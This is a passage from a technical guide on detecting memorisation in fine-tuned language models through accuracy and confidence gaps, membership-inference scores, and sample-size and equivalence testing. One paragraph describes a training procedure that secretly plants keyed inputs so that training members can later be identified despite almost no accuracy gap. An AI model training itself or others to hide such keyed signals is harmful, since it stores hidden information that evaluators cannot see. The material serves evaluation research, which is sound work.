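Perfect or near-perfect scores are a bigger problem for the base-adjusted gap, because they can change its sign. Suppose the base model gets 90% of members and 70% of non-members right, and the fine-tuned model gets 97% and 85%. The raw gap is 12 points, but the base-adjusted gap is 12 − 20 = −8, which wrongly suggests that training on questions made the model worse at them. The gap is negative because members improved by less than the 15 points that non-members did, but a 15-point improvement would have taken members to 105%.

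*Causal Duration Analysis with Diff-in-Diff* (2024) describes the same error in studies of unemployment, where the outcome is whether someone has left unemployment yet. A group in which most people have already left has little room to improve. In the paper's example, a policy has a positive effect, but the standard method estimates a negative one, with a bias about four times the size of the true effect. The parallel isn't exact, since a fine-tuned model can get a question wrong that the base model got right.

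One alternative is to assume that both groups' odds, meaning the number of right answers per wrong answer, improve by the same factor. The non-members' odds rose from 2.33 to 5.67, a factor of about 2.43. Multiplying the members' initial odds of 9 by this factor gives about 21.9, or 95.6% accuracy. The members' actual accuracy of 97% is then 1.4 points higher than expected, rather than 8 points lower. The choice matters much less in the main example, where scores are near the middle of the range and the odds version gives 6.4 points, compared with 6 for the ordinary version.

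Neither scale is correct in general. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) show in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* that parallel trends holds on every scale essentially only if the groups are as good as random, their outcomes would not have changed anyway, or the population is a mixture of these two cases. Rescaling individual right-or-wrong outcomes is harmless because it only relabels the two values. The choice of scale matters when evaluators transform average accuracies, as in the odds calculation, or measure probability or loss.

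The adjustment also fails if the base model does too badly. If the model guesses on every question, it will score about 25% on both halves, so the adjustment will subtract almost nothing even if one half is much easier to learn.

#### Subtracting only part of the base model's gap

Another method compares members and non-members on which the base model had the same result. Suppose model A answers about 84% of the non-members that the base model got right and about 44% of those it got wrong. Because this difference is about 40 points, the evaluator subtracts 40% of the base model's 7-point gap, or 2.8 points, from model A's 13-point gap. The corrected gap is 10.2 points.

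This method assumes that a member and a non-member with the same base result would be equally likely to be answered correctly if the model had trained on neither. Ding and Li (2019) prove in *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment* that if either this assumption or parallel trends holds, the true effect lies between the two estimates. For right-or-wrong outcomes, the result needs no further conditions. In the example, the estimates are 6 and 10.2, and the swapped-halves gap of 7 lies between them. If both assumptions are false, the true effect can be outside this range.

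The better estimate depends on why the base model did better on the members. If the members really are easier, subtracting 40% of the base model's gap probably corrects too little, because one right or wrong answer per question is a noisy measure of difficulty. If the split was random and the members were easier only by chance, partial subtraction is better. With equal-sized groups, full subtraction makes the estimate noisier than the raw gap when the share that carries over is below one half, as it is here.

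### Lucky guesses

On a four-option question, a model that doesn't know the answer still has about a 25% chance of getting it right. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives

k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

On four-option questions, the gap in accuracy is about three quarters of the gap in known answers, because the model would have guessed about a quarter of the memorised answers correctly anyway. The 7-point swapped-halves gap therefore corresponds to a gap of about 9.3 points in known answers. On yes-or-no questions the accuracy gap would be half the gap in known answers, so gaps from tests with different numbers of options are not directly comparable. This correction is approximate because models can often rule out some options or favour certain positions.

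Kharitonov and colleagues randomly gave each of 367,388 sentence pairs one of two equally likely labels, so a model could be right only by memorising or guessing. One of their models reached about 87% accuracy on its training data with the smallest vocabulary of word pieces, and more than 98% with the largest. Its expected accuracy on new pairs was 50%. By the two-option version of the formula, 87% accuracy means the model had memorised about 74% of the labels.

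### The gap as a test of membership

The raw gap also measures how well a simple membership test works, one that guesses "member" when the model answers correctly and "non-member" otherwise. With model A, the test would label 73% of members and 60% of non-members as members. Yeom and colleagues define a test's advantage as the difference between these two rates, here 13 points. They prove that this test's expected advantage equals the expected accuracy gap when members and non-members come from the same distribution.

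Other researchers report the same result using different measures. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) gives the share of correct guesses on an equal mix of members and non-members, which is 1/2 + gap/2, or 56.5% for model A. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) defines advantage as that share minus 1/2, which would be 6.5 points. An evaluator who confuses this advantage with the gap will be wrong by a factor of two.

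A 13-point gap is weak evidence about whether any single question was in the training set. In an equal mix of members and non-members, only about 55% of the questions that model A answers correctly would be members. About 6 of the 13 points also come from half 1 being easier rather than from memorisation.

The equality holds only for the test based on right and wrong answers. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* found that this test achieved 92.8% of the best attack's advantage on one dataset and 74.9% on another, so the best attack had a larger advantage on both.

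Yeom and colleagues also built a model whose training members can be identified even though it has almost no accuracy gap. For each training image, their training procedure added three random-looking inputs with random-looking labels, all computed from the image and secret keys. Anyone with the keys could recompute these inputs for an image and check whether the model gave the expected labels. For the larger networks on a dataset of handwritten digits, training and test accuracy differed by less than 2 points, yet this check had an advantage of at least 0.9 out of a possible 1. Test accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than with normal training.

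This was deliberate sabotage, and ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to do anything like it. But it shows that a small accuracy gap doesn't set an upper limit on how much a model has stored about its training items, because the gap reflects only what changes the model's answers to the test questions.

### How the model reached the right answer

A fine-tuned model can learn that the answer to a question is "C" without learning the content of option C. An evaluator can test for this by shuffling the options and updating the answer key. If shuffling reduces model A's accuracy on members from 73% to 66% and leaves non-members at 60%, then 7 points of the 13-point gap depended on the original order. If accuracy dropped by the same amount in both groups, a general preference for certain positions would be the more likely explanation.

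Published results on shuffling answer options vary widely. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini lost between 27 and 45 points on medical question sets after shuffling. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) found changes of less than one point for two models, averaged over six datasets. A drop of 45 points is large enough that an evaluator should first check that the grading program isn't still using the old answer key. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) ran three contamination tests on models that choose among labels and found little sign of memorisation except for a small advantage for GPT-6 Luna with the original order.

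Shuffling the options doesn't detect a model that has memorised the text of the correct one. *None of the Others* (2025) proposes replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. The memorised text is no longer there to choose, so the model has to reject each remaining option. "None of the other answers" is usually wrong in ordinary tests, so a model relying on association may score below chance. The change also makes questions harder for a model that has memorised nothing, so the evaluator should apply it to non-members too and compare the drops in accuracy.

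Accuracy can also stay level while a model comes to rely more on memorised solutions. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on maths problems and compared it after 3 and 10 epochs. Accuracy on a standard test was 75.6% after 3 epochs and 76.4% after 10, although the later version gave the reference solutions much lower probability. Adding harmless openings to the prompts, such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together," lowered average accuracy to 74.1% for the earlier version and 72.4% for the later one. On six maths tests from other sources, the later version was 2.1 points worse on average, but it did better on one. These differences are small, so they are modest evidence that longer training made the model's skill more brittle.

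Memorisation can also produce wrong answers. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) scores each token of a model's reasoning for memorisation. On ordinary versions of its tasks, correct answers scored slightly higher on average than wrong ones (0.392 against 0.356). On rare versions, wrong answers scored higher (0.468 against 0.443). If memorisation helps the model on some members but causes errors on others, the effects partly cancel, and the accuracy gap understates how much the model memorised.

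## The confidence gap and what fine-tuning does to it

The accuracy gap misses any memorisation that doesn't change which answer the model picks. The confidence gap can detect such memorisation, but it is harder to interpret because a model can be confident about a text for reasons unrelated to training on it.

### Ways to measure confidence

For questions with short answers, evaluators can average the log-probability of the correct answer over all N questions:

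mean log-probability = (1/N) × Σ log p(correct answer to question i)

For longer texts they usually use the loss per token. For a text x with n tokens,

loss(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token t | the tokens before it)

Higher confidence means lower loss, so the confidence gap in loss is the non-members' average loss minus the members'.

On multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can also use the margin, which is the probability of the correct option minus the probability of the most likely wrong option. The model answers correctly when the margin is positive, so accuracy is the share of questions with a positive margin. When the model answers wrongly, the size of the margin also shows how close it came to choosing the correct option.

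The choice between probabilities and log-probabilities affects the result. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 0.009 to the probability but 2.3 to the log-probability. A rise from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.4 to the probability and about 0.6 to the log-probability. An average of log-probabilities therefore depends heavily on the answers to which the model assigns very low probabilities.

Unlike the AUC, averages are also sensitive to single odd texts. Suppose three members have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5, and three non-members have losses of 0.4, 1.0 and 2.0. The gap between the averages is 0.4. There are nine ways to pair a member with a non-member, and the member has the lower loss in six of them, so the AUC is 0.67. If the last non-member had a loss of 20 instead of 2, the gap would rise to 6.4 but the AUC would stay the same.

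Privacy researchers often report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate alongside the AUC. They set a cutoff that only 1% of non-members pass and count the share of members that pass it. That share can be low even when the AUC looks good. In *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical questions and answers. Raw loss separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.770, but at a 1% false-positive rate it identified only 4.2% of the members.

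Expected calibration error has nothing to do with membership. It measures whether the model's confidence in its own answers matches how often they are right. The evaluator sorts the answers into groups by confidence and computes

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group m) × |accuracy in group m − average confidence in group m|

If a model gives every answer with a confidence of about 0.95 and gets 75% of them right, its calibration error is 0.20.

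### Why confidence can rise while accuracy stays flat

Suppose a model trains on two four-option questions, with these invented probabilities:

| | Correct option, before | Best wrong option, before | Correct option, after | Best wrong option, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Question 2 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The model gets question 1 right and question 2 wrong both before and after fine-tuning, so its accuracy stays at 50%. Its mean log-probability rises from −1.90 to −0.48, and its margin rises from 0.15 to 0.94 on question 1 and from −0.75 to −0.05 on question 2. Accuracy doesn't reflect the large effect that fine-tuning had on both questions.

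This happens because each step of supervised fine-tuning pushes up the correct token's score with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push weakens as p grows, but it doesn't stop when the correct option becomes the most likely one. At p = 0.45 the model would already answer question 1 correctly, yet 1 − p is still 0.55. Training can therefore keep raising the model's confidence on a member long after this stops affecting accuracy.

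The same rule lowers the probability of every alternative, including valid ones. Ruan and colleagues use this to explain why their over-trained maths model kept its test accuracy while the probability it gave to the reference solutions fell. A maths problem often has several correct solutions, and the training data usually shows one. After many epochs the model gives one route a very high probability and the others almost none, but that route may still lead to the right answer. They saw the same pattern in a model they fine-tuned to write code. Between epochs 2 and 10, its perplexity on the reference programs for a standard test rose from 1.82 to 4.08, while the share of problems it solved rose from 47% to 51%.

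Fine-tuning can lower the loss on members while raising it on non-members, so the confidence gap can widen partly because the model has become worse at predicting texts it hasn't seen. An evaluator should report both losses next to the base model's, not only the gap between members and non-members.

Ruan and colleagues also compared how well calibrated the maths model was after 3 epochs and after 10. They sampled answers from each version and measured the model's confidence in an answer as its average token probability. The calibration error was 0.145 after 3 epochs and 0.204 after 10, and most of the answers sampled after 10 epochs had a confidence above 0.9.

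#### Right answers against wrong answers

The confidence gap between members and non-members is easy to confuse with the gap between right and wrong answers. Models are often more confident when they are right, which is useful because users can then treat low confidence as a warning, but it isn't evidence of memorisation. Suppose the hospital's model gives its chosen option an average probability of 0.9 when it is right and 0.6 when it is wrong, on members and non-members alike. A model that had memorised nothing could have the same 0.3 gap between right and wrong answers.

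A gap in accuracy can also produce a gap in confidence. This model is 92% accurate on members and 70% on non-members, and its average confidence in its chosen option is 0.876 on members and 0.81 on non-members. The difference of about 0.07 comes entirely from the accuracy gap, so it adds no evidence beyond that gap. To avoid this, an evaluator should measure the probability of the correct answer, whether or not the model chose it.

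### Separating membership from easy text

Raw loss depends on how predictable a text is as well as on whether the model trained on it. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a model on patient notes. A standard consent form that was never in the training data might have a loss of 0.6, because much of its wording is common, while an unusual case note from the training data might have a loss of 1.9. A test based on loss alone would wrongly rank the consent form as more likely to be a member than the case note.

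#### Comparing with the base model

The usual correction subtracts the loss that the base model assigns to the same text:

score(x) = loss(x; base model) − loss(x; fine-tuned model)

The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the fine-tuned and base models give the text, divided by the text's length. If the base model's loss was 0.7 on the consent form and 2.9 on the case note, the scores are 0.1 and 1.0, and the case note now looks like the member. Savine connects this comparison with counterfactual memorisation, using the base model in place of a model that never trained on the text. The base model is an imperfect substitute because it also lacks everything else the fine-tuning data taught.

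In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters for three epochs on 10,000 synthetic educational texts. The average loss per token fell by 0.393 on members and by 0.331 on held-out texts from the same source. The held-out improvement, about 84% of the improvement on members, is distribution-level learning. The remaining 0.062 is the base-adjusted confidence gap.

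The correction helps more in some studies than in others. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) tested two fine-tuned diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in parallel instead of writing from left to right. Its measure had average AUCs of 0.90 and 0.94 with the base model as a reference, and 0.61 and 0.64 without it. Lu and colleagues found almost no benefit for ordinary models. Using the base model as a reference raised the AUC on their medical questions from 0.770 to 0.796 but lowered it on medical instructions from 0.907 to 0.885.

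In *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned only the output layer of Llama 2 on a dataset that pairs facts with sentences. Raw loss had an AUC of 0.90, but subtracting the base model's loss lowered it to 0.68. The non-members came from the dataset's official test set rather than a random draw, so they may have been harder for any model to predict. If so, the subtraction would remove that difference, and the lower figure would be closer to the truth.

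The correction can also fail after heavy training, for much the same reason that near-perfect scores distort the base-adjusted accuracy gap. Suppose an easy member's loss falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and a hard non-member's falls from 3.0 to 2.2. The member improved by 0.45, which is nearly all it could, and the non-member by 0.8. Comparing with the base model therefore ranks the non-member as more likely to be in the training set, whereas raw loss ranks the two correctly. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of reversal in models fine-tuned on chatbot conversations. Comparing with the base model helped early in training, but measures that ignored the base model did better once the models had badly overfitted.

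#### Looking only where the model errs

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) argue in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* that averaging over all tokens hides most of the evidence. Where the fine-tuned model already predicts the right next token, the base model usually does too, and the push of 1 − p is small. Where the model's top prediction is wrong, the push is large for texts in the training data, while non-members get no direct push.

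EZ-MIA uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. At each one, it measures how much fine-tuning changed the correct token's log-probability. The score is the total increase divided by the total decrease. A text with four such positions and changes of +0.9, +0.5, +0.2 and −0.4 scores 1.6 / 0.4 = 4. A text with changes of +0.9, +0.1, −0.6 and −0.5 scores 1.0 / 1.1, or about 0.9.

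To check the reasoning, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, on Wikipedia text and counted how often fine-tuning had moved the correct token up the model's ranking. Where the model's prediction was wrong, this happened 69% of the time for members and 52% for non-members. Where it was right, the figures were 32% and 28%.

They then scored 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from each of three datasets. These are some of the AUCs:

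| Model and data | Raw loss | Loss compared with the base model | Error positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 0.725 | 0.810 | 0.984 |
| GPT-2, news articles for summarising | 0.742 | 0.961 | 0.993 |
| Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | 0.553 | 0.623 | 0.771 |
| Llama 2 7B, short news | 0.691 | 0.844 | 0.961 |

An evaluator who used raw loss would probably conclude that the Llama 2 model in the third row had memorised very little, but the last column shows that it held more information about its training texts. A near-zero gap in average loss is therefore weak evidence against memorisation.

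The method is least reliable on texts of unusual length. In a test on news articles with one of the larger GPT-2 models, the non-members the method wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. The base model had done unusually badly on most of these flagged texts. The members the method missed were longer than average.

In multiple-choice tests, the counterpart to error positions is the set of questions that the fine-tuned model still gets wrong. The accuracy gap does not show how training changed the model's predictions on these questions. If the probability of the correct option has risen much more for the members among them than for the non-members, the model has probably stored something about those members.

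#### Short windows

Chen and colleagues compared about 10 million tokens one at a time to find where in a text the evidence of membership lies. Fine-tuning had barely changed the loss on most tokens. Loss fell most on terms typical of the whole dataset, which were just as common in non-members. Members differed most clearly from non-members on tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted worse than the base model did, where loss rose slightly less for members. Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning shifts probability from some tokens to the dataset's typical terms, and that training on a text partly protects its tokens from this. The result fits that of Ilić and colleagues, who also located the evidence at tokens that the model predicts badly.

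A text's average improvement is noisy because a single term can change it a lot. If the loss on one technical term in a 100-token text falls by 8, the text's average improvement goes up by 0.08, which is more than the average difference of 0.062 between members and non-members.

Their solution is to slide a window of a few tokens along the text. At each position, the evaluator adds up the window's losses under each model and records only which total is lower. The score is the share of windows in which the fine-tuned model has the lower total. With windows of four tokens, the technical term affects at most 4 of the 97 windows, however much its loss changes. Windows of 3 to 10 tokens worked best, because single tokens are too noisy and long windows are likely to include an extreme one. The final score averages over several window lengths.

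Across eleven datasets, this method had an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best of thirteen earlier methods. At a 1% false-positive rate it caught 14.6% of members, compared with 5.2%. The ordinary loss is still a fair measure for an evaluator who wants only the average gap over a large test set. The window score is more useful when the average is unstable, or when the evaluator wants to know how many texts show an effect.

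#### How much the loss can still fall

Lu and colleagues propose a measure based on how training slows down. When they fine-tuned a model for five epochs, 74% of the total fall in loss came in the first epoch. Further training should therefore reduce the loss only slightly on a text the model has already trained on, and by more on a new text.

To test this, they fine-tuned the model on the medical questions for two epochs, then trained it briefly on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members and measured how far the loss on each example fell. The average fall was 0.125 for members and 0.368 for non-members. An evaluator with access to the weights can run this test on a copy of the model.

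Someone who can only query the model needs a substitute for the extra training. The paper's method, ICP-MIA, puts a helpful passage in front of the text and measures how much the text's probability rises. The passage can be a similar example from a public dataset, or a version of the text's own answer with some words masked or rewritten. The rise had a moderate rank correlation (0.55) with the fall in loss from one real training step.

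On the medical questions, the version that uses altered copies of the text had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.770 for raw loss. The version that uses public examples had an AUC of 0.827 on the same questions, but it did worse than raw loss on the medical instructions (0.838 against 0.907). Neither version beat raw loss for a Pythia model fine-tuned on news summaries. The model's confidence in a text can also have little room to rise because the text is easy or was in the pre-training data, so this measure doesn't fully isolate the effect of fine-tuning either.

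### How the gap depends on training

#### Epochs and overfitting

Repeated training on the same examples is the main cause of a large confidence gap. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) reports this for a model fine-tuned on competition maths problems. Loss separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.491 before fine-tuning, 0.661 after one epoch and 0.908 after two.

Ran and colleagues fine-tuned three base models with LoRA on each of three datasets (news articles, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions) and tracked the nine resulting models through ten epochs. Perplexity on held-out text fell, then rose as the models overfitted. The gap between training and held-out perplexity kept growing, and so did the AUC. By epoch 10, the best measures approached an AUC of 1.0 for some models. At epoch 3, when held-out perplexity was still fairly low, the best AUCs for Llama 2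 were between 0.72 and 0.78. Ran and colleagues consider three epochs the more realistic setting, because a developer who wants a useful model would stop around there.

Ruan and colleagues found a smaller increase in their maths model, where the AUC for raw loss rose from 0.585 after 3 epochs to 0.722 after 10. Accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer the earlier version.

Signals are even weaker when a developer trains on large and varied data. Shi and colleagues closely matched members and non-members across the training stages of the open OLMo 2 models, and no measure they tested had an average AUC above 0.68.

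#### Which parameters the developer trains

Full fine-tuning usually leaves a larger gap than LoRA. Ilić and colleagues trained the same models both ways on the news articles and applied their error-position score at a 1% false-positive rate. The score identified 82.6% of members after full fine-tuning and 1.5% after LoRA for GPT-2, and 99.0% and 17.6% for Llama 2 7B. They tried only one LoRA configuration, and the difference may partly reflect LoRA changing the models less overall, rather than storing less for the same gain in skill.

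Memorisation also depends on where the LoRA matrices are placed. Savine found that adapting the value and output matrices of the attention layers led to more memorisation than adapting the query and key matrices. Ran and colleagues' best AUC for Llama 2 on news articles was 0.765 when they adapted every type of layer, and 0.620 when they left out two of the three matrices in each feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes tokens one by one. Dropout, which switches off a random share of the trainable units at each training step, reduced the best AUC by up to 0.154 with little loss in performance.

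Prompt-based tuning changes even less. The developer freezes the whole model and trains only a few vectors that go in front of the input or into the attention layers. Hou and colleagues compared three such methods with LoRA and with training only the output layer, all on Llama 2 7B for five epochs. On Wikipedia text, raw loss gave an AUC of 0.889 for output-layer training, 0.787 for LoRA and 0.478 to 0.487 for the prompt-based methods.

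Failure to learn doesn't fully explain the low figures for prompt-based tuning. Two of the three methods had lower perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text than LoRA did (7.6 and 8.0, compared with 8.3). But on the dataset of facts and sentences, all three had higher perplexity than LoRA and AUCs of 0.58 to 0.63. The AUC for prompt-based tuning also stayed roughly constant over further epochs, while it climbed steadily for LoRA and the output layer. Hou and colleagues suggest that the learned prefix redirects the model's attention without changing how the model represents each text. The few vectors these methods train also have little room to store thousands of texts.

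#### Reinforcement learning

A small confidence gap means much less after reinforcement learning. Tao, Wang and colleagues argue in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) that the usual signals in the loss disappear because the model never trains towards a fixed answer text. A reference solution may be very different from the attempts that earned a reward, so training need not lower its loss.

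Tao and colleagues built a benchmark called RL-MIA to test this. They mixed half the problems from each of the 2024 and 2025 AIME maths competitions into a large training set and left out the rest. They also used two kinds of computer-generated logic puzzle, which no base model could have been trained on. Existing likelihood measures did little better than guessing, even when applied to the model's own responses.

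Accuracy may show an effect that the loss misses. In *From Representation to Readout*, the same kind of maths problems that gave an AUC of 0.908 after two supervised epochs were almost undetectable from the loss after reinforcement learning. The researchers put 64 test problems among 640 training prompts and held out another 64. Accuracy on the members rose from 14.1% to 17.0%, while accuracy on the non-members fell from 13.2% to 8.8%. The accuracy gap grew from 0.9 to 8.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 15.9). This is only modest evidence of memorisation, because there were few problems and more than half of the change came from the non-members' decline.

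Confidence is the more sensitive measure after supervised fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning the evaluator should look at accuracy over repeated attempts. The exception may be a model that replies to multiple-choice questions with a single letter, because the rewarded output is then the correct answer itself and training should raise that letter's probability directly.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, measured changes in a model's behaviour instead of its confidence in a fixed text. They sampled several answers to each question from the base model and the trained one, then trained a classifier on how often each model was right and how differently the two weighted the same words. On maths problems the classifier had AUCs between 0.71 and 0.84, compared with 0.50 to 0.65 for thirteen variants of likelihood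 measures, including some that compared the trained model with the base model.

The AUC depended strongly on what the model could do before training. On questions it answered correctly every time both before and after training, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.55. On questions where its success rate was neither perfect both times nor zero both times, the AUC was between 0.77 and 0.94.

GRPO, a common training algorithm, scores each attempt at a question by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward of all the attempts, and dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, the successes score about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6, so training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. If all 8 succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A question can therefore be in the training set and have almost no effect on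 the model.

Tao and colleagues look for a different sign of training, that the model gets stuck on one line of reasoning. They have the model solve a problem, then show it its own solution and ask for a different one. At each token of both answers, they measure the entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If the two entropy patterns are very similar, the model has probably repeated its first approach, which they take as a sign that the problem was in the training data. Entropy alone doesn't reveal this, because reinforcement learning also narrows the model's answers to problems it never trained on.

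Measures of behaviour have the same weakness as raw loss, since they are also affected by how easy an item is. Most of the non-members that Liu and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged were questions that the base model already handled fairly well. Reinforcement learning had made the model more reliable on these questions even though they were not in the training set.

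## Sample size, null results and claims about single items

The reinforcement-learning experiment had only 64 problems in each group, so the confidence interval for the accuracy gap (the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well) ran from almost no memorisation to a great deal. The interval's width depends largely on the number of items, so an evaluator should work out how large a gap a test can detect before running it.

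### How large a gap a test can detect

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. A different sample would give a somewhat different score, and the standard error (SE) measures how much scores typically vary from one sample to the next. For an accuracy gap between two separate groups of items,

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

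where p₁ and n₁ are the accuracy on members and the number of members, and p₂ and n₂ are the same for non-members. With 200 items on each side and accuracy near 60%, the standard error is √(2 × 0.24/200), or about 4.9 points.

Evaluators usually call a gap statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens only 5% of the time when there is no real difference. Here that means a measured gap of at least 9.6 points. If the true gap were exactly 9.6 points, the measured gap would fall short of that half the time. Evaluators usually aim to detect a real gap four times in five, which requires the true gap to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or about 2.8 standard errors (14 points) in total.

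| Items on each side | Standard error | Smallest gap found four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.9 points | 14 points |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 6 points |
| 2,000 | 1.5 points | 4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 2 points |

Small tests also exaggerate the gaps they find. If the true gap is 5 points, a test with 200 members and 200 non-members gives a significant result only about 17% of the time. When it does, the measured gap is almost always 9.6 points or more, nearly twice the true one.

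An evaluator who can't get more questions can still make the test more precise. Miller suggests scoring each question by the probability the model gives to the correct option, instead of marking one sampled answer right or wrong. In an example where the questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, this removes two thirds of the variance, so 200 questions are as informative as 600. The average score is the model's expected accuracy when it samples its answers, which can differ from its accuracy when it always gives its most probable answer.

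A swapped-halves design also helps, because the evaluator can compare the two models question by question. If each half has 200 questions, accuracy is near 60%, and the two models' results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap is √(0.48 × 0.5/400), or about 2.4 percentage points. This is half the standard error for a single run.

### Why related questions count for less

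These formulas assume that the questions are independent. If the 200 items are really 40 questions in five wordings each, the extra wordings add little information. The usual correction divides the number of items by the design effect:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here m is the number of items in each family and r is the correlation between results within a family. r is 0 if items in a family are no more alike than items from different families, and 1 if the model gets every item in a family right or every item wrong. With r = 0.3, the 200 items are equivalent to 200/2.2, or about 91, independent items. The standard error of the gap rises from 4.9 to 7.3 points, and the smallest gap the test can reliably detect rises from 14 to about 20 points.

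Even a weak correlation within families can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the families are large. *AMEL* (2026), which studies how earlier messages in a conversation affect a model's judgments, collected 8,387 scores on only 63 items. The correlation between scores on the same item was 0.066, but with about 133 scores per item, the effective sample size was about 870.

Evaluators can also calculate the correction directly from the scores. For each pair of questions in the same family, Miller's clustered standard error multiplies their differences from the average score, then adds up the products. This increases the standard error when the model tends to get questions in the same family right or wrong together. The corrected standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another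 reading test.

A new family adds more information than a new wording. With a within-family correlation of 0.3, 40 families provide at most as much information as 40/0.3, or about 133, independent questions, however many wordings the evaluator writes.

### What a null result can support

An evaluator who tests 200 members and 200 non-members and finds no significant difference would be wrong to conclude that the model did not memorise, because a test of this size would miss a true gap of 5 points more than four times in five. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found this mistake throughout psychology. In one journal, 108 articles used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based the claim only on a non-significant result.

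No test can show that a gap is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is smaller than some margin. The evaluator chooses the margin before seeing the data, perhaps 5 points, and then tests whether the data rule out gaps above +5 and below −5. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval (the measured gap plus or minus 1.645 standard errors) lies between −5 and +5.

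Suppose members score 61% and non-members 60%. Neither of these tests finds a significant difference, but only the larger one supports a claim:

| Items on each side | Measured gap | 90% interval | Within ±5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 point | −7.1 to 9.1 | No |
| 2,000 | 1 point | −1.5 to 3.5 | Yes |

With 2,000 members and 2,000 non-members, the evaluator can report that training on an item raised accuracy on questions like these by less than 5 percentage points on average. The data support this claim, which is narrower than "the model did not memorise".

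Since memorisation normally raises accuracy on members, an evaluator could test only the upper limit. Lakens allows this one-sided test, and it needs fewer items. But testing both limits also catches a large negative gap, which might mean that the members were harder or that someone mislabelled the two groups.

The number of items needed on each side for an 80% chance of passing the two-sided test, if the true gap is zero, is approximately

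n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.28)² / margin²

When accuracy is near 60%, an equivalence test of members against non-members needs about 1,640 items in each group for a margin of 5 points, about 10,300 for 2 points and about 41,000 for 1 point. It needs more if the true gap in accuracy is not zero.

The margin should depend on how the results will be used. If the hospital would make the same decision about its model whether or not memorisation had inflated the score by 3 points, 3 points is a reasonable margin. It should be chosen before the data are seen, because any data will pass if the margin is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates margins from the data but avoids this problem by reporting them only as the size of effect that the data rule out. One of its replications had 33 cases and could rule out only effects larger than 0.427 standard deviations, so the paper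 treats that result as inconclusive.

Few developers follow this practice. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a model performs as well as the original after compression, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory. None of the claims used a numerical margin set in advance.

Singh also provides tables of how many items such a claim needs, but a two-sided test needs about 39% more than they list. Their formula uses 0.84 where Lakens uses 1.28, so when there is no real difference, a test of the recommended size would pass about 60% of the time, not the stated 80%.

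### Training runs and subsets

A standard error calculated from the items covers only the choice of items. The result also depends on randomness in training, such as the order of the data. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) measured this by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on clinical notes three times, with the same members, non-members and training settings but a different random seed each time. The AUC of the paper's membership test was 0.884, 0.828 and 0.827 in the three runs.

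Resampling the evaluation texts suggested an uncertainty of only about 0.002 for each figure, but changing the seed moved the result more than 25 times as far. Someone who compared two fine-tuning recipes with one run each could easily mistake a difference of 0.05 between seeds for a difference between recipes. However, the five membership tests ranked in the same order for all three seeds, so comparisons between tests on the same model seem more reliable.

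One training run is enough for a developer deciding whether to release a particular model, because the decision concerns only that model. A claim about a training recipe needs several runs, with a standard error calculated from the variation between them. For these three AUCs, that standard error is about 0.02.

Searching through subsets can also produce large gaps by chance. Suppose an evaluator with 2,000 items a side breaks the results down into 20 medical specialties, with 100 items a side in each. The standard error for each specialty is about 6.9 points. Even if the model memorised nothing, the largest of the 20 gaps would be about 13 points on average, and there would be a 64% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level.

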